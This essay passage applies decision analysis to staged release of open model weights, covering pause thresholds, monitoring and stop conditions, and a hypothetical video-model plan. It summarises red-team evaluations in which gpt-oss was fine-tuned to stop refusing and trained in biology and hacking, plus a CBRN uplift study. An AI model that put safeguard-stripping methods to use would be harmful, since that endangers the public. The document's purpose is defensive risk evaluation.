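Let p be the chance that publishing the weights leads to serious harm, H the size of that harm, B the benefit of publishing and c the loss from pausing. Let s, redefined here, be the chance that the stage reveals the harm if publishing would cause it. Assume for now that the stage gives no false alarms and does no harm itself, and that withholding the weights prevents all the harm.

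A developer that publishes at once can expect B − pH. If it stages the release, it withholds the weights when the stage reveals coming harm, which has probability ps, and otherwise publishes. It can then expect:

B(1 − ps) − p(1 − s)H − c

When the developer would otherwise publish, staging pays if this is more than B − pH, which simplifies to:

ps(H − B) > c

The left side is the chance that the stage prevents a mistake, multiplied by the net loss from that mistake. Suppose p is 0.05, H is 100, B is 8 and c is 0.5. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. The expected harm of 5 is less than the benefit of 8, so without more evidence the developer would publish. Staging is worthwhile if s is more than 0.5 / (0.05 × 92), or about 0.11. Even a stage that would miss the harm five times in six is worthwhile, because the harm is much larger than the loss from waiting.

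Traeger's rule gives the same answer. With s at one half, publishing now is worth 3. Publishing after the pause would be worth 2.5 if nothing were learned, and learning adds 2.3, so waiting is worth 4.8. A perfect stage would add 4.6, so no pause in this example could justify losing more than that to delay.

Now suppose that p is 0.2. The expected harm is 20, so without more evidence the developer would withhold the weights and get nothing. Staging has to beat zero, and it pays if:

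B(1 − ps) − p(1 − s)H > c

If s is 0.9, the left side is 4.56 and the stage is worthwhile. If s is 0.02, the left side is about −11.6 and the stage is far from worthwhile.

| | Would otherwise publish | Would otherwise withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm, p | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm, against a benefit of 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Result that changes the decision | An alarm | A null finding |
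| Smallest s that justifies the pause | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The required s differs so much because the developer's starting estimate determines which result has to change its decision. With these stakes, publishing is right when the chance of harm is below 8%. A developer that starts at 5% would already publish, so the stage is useful because an occasional alarm would stop the release. A developer that starts at 20% would publish only if finding nothing brought its estimate below 8%. Finding nothing lowers the estimate to 2.4% if s is 0.9, but only to 19.7% if s is 0.02. At the lower s, the developer would still withhold the weights and the pause would have been wasted.

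The more dangerous a developer thinks its model is, the better its monitoring has to be before a few months without detected misuse can justify release. By August 2019, OpenAI planned to publish the full GPT-2 unless something changed its mind, so it belongs in the first column. If misuse took a median of eight months to begin and had a 30% chance of being noticed, s for OpenAI's last window would have been about 0.06, which is too low at these stakes.

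### Relaxing the assumptions

False alarms raise the minimum s that justifies staging, because they make a developer withhold a harmless model. Let f be the chance of an alarm when no harm is coming. A developer that would otherwise publish should then stage the release if ps(H − B) exceeds c + (1 − p)fB. With f at 0.1, s has to be at least 0.27 instead of 0.11. A developer can reduce this loss by investigating an alarm before it gives up on publishing.

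A stage that allows misuse may also cause harm. If a quarter of the harm happens during the first stage, the stage with p at 0.2 and s at 0.9 is no longer worthwhile, since the developer could have avoided that harm by publishing nothing. A developer that would otherwise publish everything has less reason to worry about harm during the stage, because the same people could have done at least as much harm with the full model.

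Withholding may prevent only part of the harm, since people can turn to other models. If it prevents half, s has to be at least 0.24 in the first example. If it prevents less than 8%, the developer should publish even if harm is certain, because the harm prevented would be smaller than the benefit lost. No stage can then change the decision. A developer is roughly in this position once an equivalent model is public.

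The rule also treats release as all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some results about irreversible choices need modifying when intermediate levels of development are possible. For a model, the most useful intermediate choice is often to repair the fault before releasing the weights, which keeps most of the benefit of release.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a test that led to changes to a model's safeguards. With the model's help, 527 people without expert knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 specialists assessed them. Some results, mainly for radiological weapons, met or came close to limits that the researchers had set beforehand. The model then received extra training and an updated content filter, and its results in a second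 test were within the limits. The study measured how good the plans looked to experts, since nobody carried them out. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to fine-tune the retrained version and test it again.

### Choosing the misuse, the window and the stage

"Misuse" is too vague to monitor. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial, so that they cannot change the question to fit the results. Developers can also use the description to estimate how long the misuse would take to begin and where signs of it might appear.

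The expected onset lag then determines how long the window should be. A longer window always reveals more, but under the earlier formula each extra day reveals less than the one before, while the drawbacks of waiting that day may be just as large. The developer should stop waiting when the drawbacks of another day would outweigh what it is likely to reveal. For some misuses, even the first day isn't worth waiting, and the developer needs another source of evidence.

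The stage also has to permit the misuse it is meant to reveal, which a filtered hosted service often does not. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights will usually not want to restrict the training data, because restrictions would hide that misuse. This is hard to accept when the misuse involves weapons. A developer could compromise by letting people submit any data and recording what they submit, but refusing to run the fine-tuned model if it is dangerous.

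Casper and colleagues also describe split deployment, in which users run part of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server. Users get more freedom than with an ordinary hosted service, and the developer can still revoke their access. But the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Researchers do not yet know how hard that would be for a large model.

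Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards adds more dangerous ability the larger the model is. In a release staged by size, a small version without safeguards may therefore make the full model look safer than it is, even if the two behave alike with safeguards on.

### Reporting channels and stop conditions

The developer needs to hear about misuse before the window closes. It can agree in advance with hosting platforms, victims' hotlines, security companies and forum moderators on what they will report, to whom and how quickly. Three channels that each have a 30% chance of detecting a case will together detect about 66% of cases, if they miss cases independently of one another.

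Developers can measure how likely their monitoring is to detect misuse. They could commission harmless mock cases of misuse, with the consent of the sites involved, and count how many their monitoring finds. If it finds 6 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is more than anyone knew about the monitoring of GPT-2. It is also probably too high, because mock cases tend to be easier to find than misuse by people who are trying to hide it.

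A stop condition should specify a measurement, a limit, a date and the action that follows. It should also specify what happens if the result's margin of error spans the limit. Suppose OpenAI had said in advance that it would withhold the full GPT-2 if its stories scored at least half a point higher for credibility than those of the 774M version. The October survey could not have shown whether the model reached that limit, because its results were compatible with a gain of up to about 0.6 points. Calculating the necessary sample size beforehand would have revealed the problem while there was still time to recruit more readers.

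The plan should also list any events that would end the pause early, such as a rival publishing an equivalent model. Publishing the conditions before the stage begins, or giving them to an outside body, makes it harder to change the limit later.

When monitoring finds nothing, the report should state how long the developer watched, where it looked, and which misuses it looked for. It should also estimate the chance that each misuse would have been seen in that time if it was going to happen. Readers can then calculate how much the null finding should reassure them. The estimates will be rough, so a range is more honest than a single figure.

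### Trials of medicines

Medicine has a longer tradition of staged release. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, then often to thousands. Researchers decide beforehand what they will measure, and in many large trials an independent committee can stop the work early if patients are harmed. Doctors keep reporting side effects after the drug reaches the market.

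Drug trials are good at detecting harm because researchers know who took the drug and examine them on fixed dates. A comparison group shows how many would have fallen ill anyway. A developer that publishes weights has no list of users, but it can imitate the comparison group by tracking abuse of rival models in the same places over the same weeks. If abuse rises equally across all the models, the new release is probably not the cause.

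Even a well-run drug trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Surveillance after approval exists partly for this reason, and it works because a regulator can change a drug's instructions or take it off the market. Nobody can recall released model weights, so developers can use surveillance after the last stage to warn defenders and inform the next release, but not to correct the current one.

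The comparison with drug trials is weakest for staging by size, because each stage releases a different model, while early and late trials test the same drug. Misuse also depends on people's plans, unlike side effects.

### When fine-tuning tests can replace waiting

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights. The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the model further but could not build one like it, and then did what such an attacker might do.

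The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one copy in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. The biology training included finding mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures.

On long written questions about creating biological threats, the version OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored above the researchers' 20% estimate for human experts, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

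The copy of the model trained on 264 practice hacking challenges improved little. Neither it nor the original could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the copy's failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from the hacking itself.

OpenAI compared these copies with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy. The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others, and the hacking copy did not beat o3 on any. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology copy did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading open-weight model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to publish. The "High" level existed before the tests,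 so it is close to a stop condition, although the paper leaves the final judgement to a broader review.

A test like this can replace waiting when the question is what the weights would let an attacker do and the developer can imitate that attacker. It is most useful for slow and secret misuses, because waiting a few months reveals almost nothing about them.

It cannot show how many people would misuse the model or what the true worst case is. Wallace and colleagues had small sets of training data and simple tools, and did not try to restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can also merge models, remove parts of them or compress them, and that results can change with the details of the fine-tuning. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a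 system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Comparisons with rival models have a different bias. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, so the scores of those models probably understate their capabilities. This made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which is the safer direction for an error.

Fine-tuning tests and public stages work best in that order. If the fine-tuned model cannot do a harmful task even with expert help, p falls, and a pause to watch for that misuse may no longer be justified. If it can, the developer knows which misuse to watch for during the public stage.

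### A plan for a hypothetical video model

Suppose a developer has trained a video generator in two sizes and wants to publish the weights of both. The smaller version is about as good as models people can already download, and the larger is better than any of them. The developer is worried about two misuses. One is making sexual videos of real people, which tends to start quickly. The other is fraud in which a criminal impersonates a company's finance director on a video call and tells an employee to transfer money. That probably starts slowly, because the criminal also has to research the company and needs somewhere to send the money.

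For each misuse, the developer uses the values from the first example (p = 0.05, H = 100, B = 8) and estimates the loss from a 28-day pause at 0.5. It calculates s by multiplying the chances that misuse begins within the window, that somebody notices and reports it, and that the smaller version is a good guide to the larger one. All these figures are assumptions.

| | Sexual videos of real people | Fraud on video calls |
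|---|---|---|
| Median onset lag | 7 days | 240 days |
| Begins within 28 days | 94% | 8% |
| Noticed and reported in time | 60% | 20% |
| Smaller version is a good guide | 80% | 80% |
| Chance the stage reveals it, s | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Value of the evidence, against a cost of 0.5 | 2.07 | 0.06 |

Under these assumptions, the four-week pause is worthwhile for sexual videos, for which the best length is about 25 days. It is not worthwhile for fraud, and a longer pause would not change that, because each extra day adds at most 0.002 to the value of the evidence and brings a loss of about 0.018.

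Before publishing anything, the developer fine-tunes both versions to find out whether they can produce sexual videos of a consenting adult volunteer. If they can't, and the developer lowers its estimate of p to 1%, the pause is no longer worthwhile. If they can, the developer still doesn't know whether people who make abusive videos will prefer this model to the ones they have. It can learn that only from public use, so it publishes the smaller version's weights. This adds some risk, but not much while equally good models are available.

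Over the next four weeks, the developer searches general and sexual forums for the names of its model and its rivals, and collects reports from hosting platforms and victims' hotlines. It has promised to withhold the larger weights if the model's share of mentions in the sexual forums is more than twice its share in the general ones. In the Reddit searches by Kamachee and colleagues, Wan 2 would have exceeded that limit, but Mochi 1 would not. The developer would have to check the limit against data from the first weeks of earlier releases, because a new model may attract only a few mentions. It would also stop the release if the number of confirmed reports of victims exceeded an agreed threshold, regardless of the forum results.

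For fraud, the developer relies on tests of the larger version. It asks a security company to run drills in which callers use the fine-tuned model to impersonate managers, with the employers' agreement and no real money. Other callers use the best model that anyone can already download. The developer will hold back the weights if callers using its model deceive a share of employees at least ten percentage points higher than callers using the downloadable model do. If callers using the downloadable model deceive 20% of employees, testing about 300 employees for each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. The developer also asks fraud investigators what criminals have done with older video models, which have been public long enough for slow-developing misuse to begin.

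Under the plan, the pause ends early in one case, when another company publishes a model as good as the larger version. If that happens on day 10, the developer reviews its decision that week.

If the four weeks pass without an alarm, the developer publishes what it watched and how likely it was to detect each kind of misuse had it occurred. Its estimate for sexual videos falls from 5% to 2.8%. Its estimate for fraud falls only from 5% to 4.9%, so the case for release has to rest on the drills. After the release, the developer keeps collecting reports of fraud for at least two years, because they can inform decisions about later models even though they will come too late for this one.
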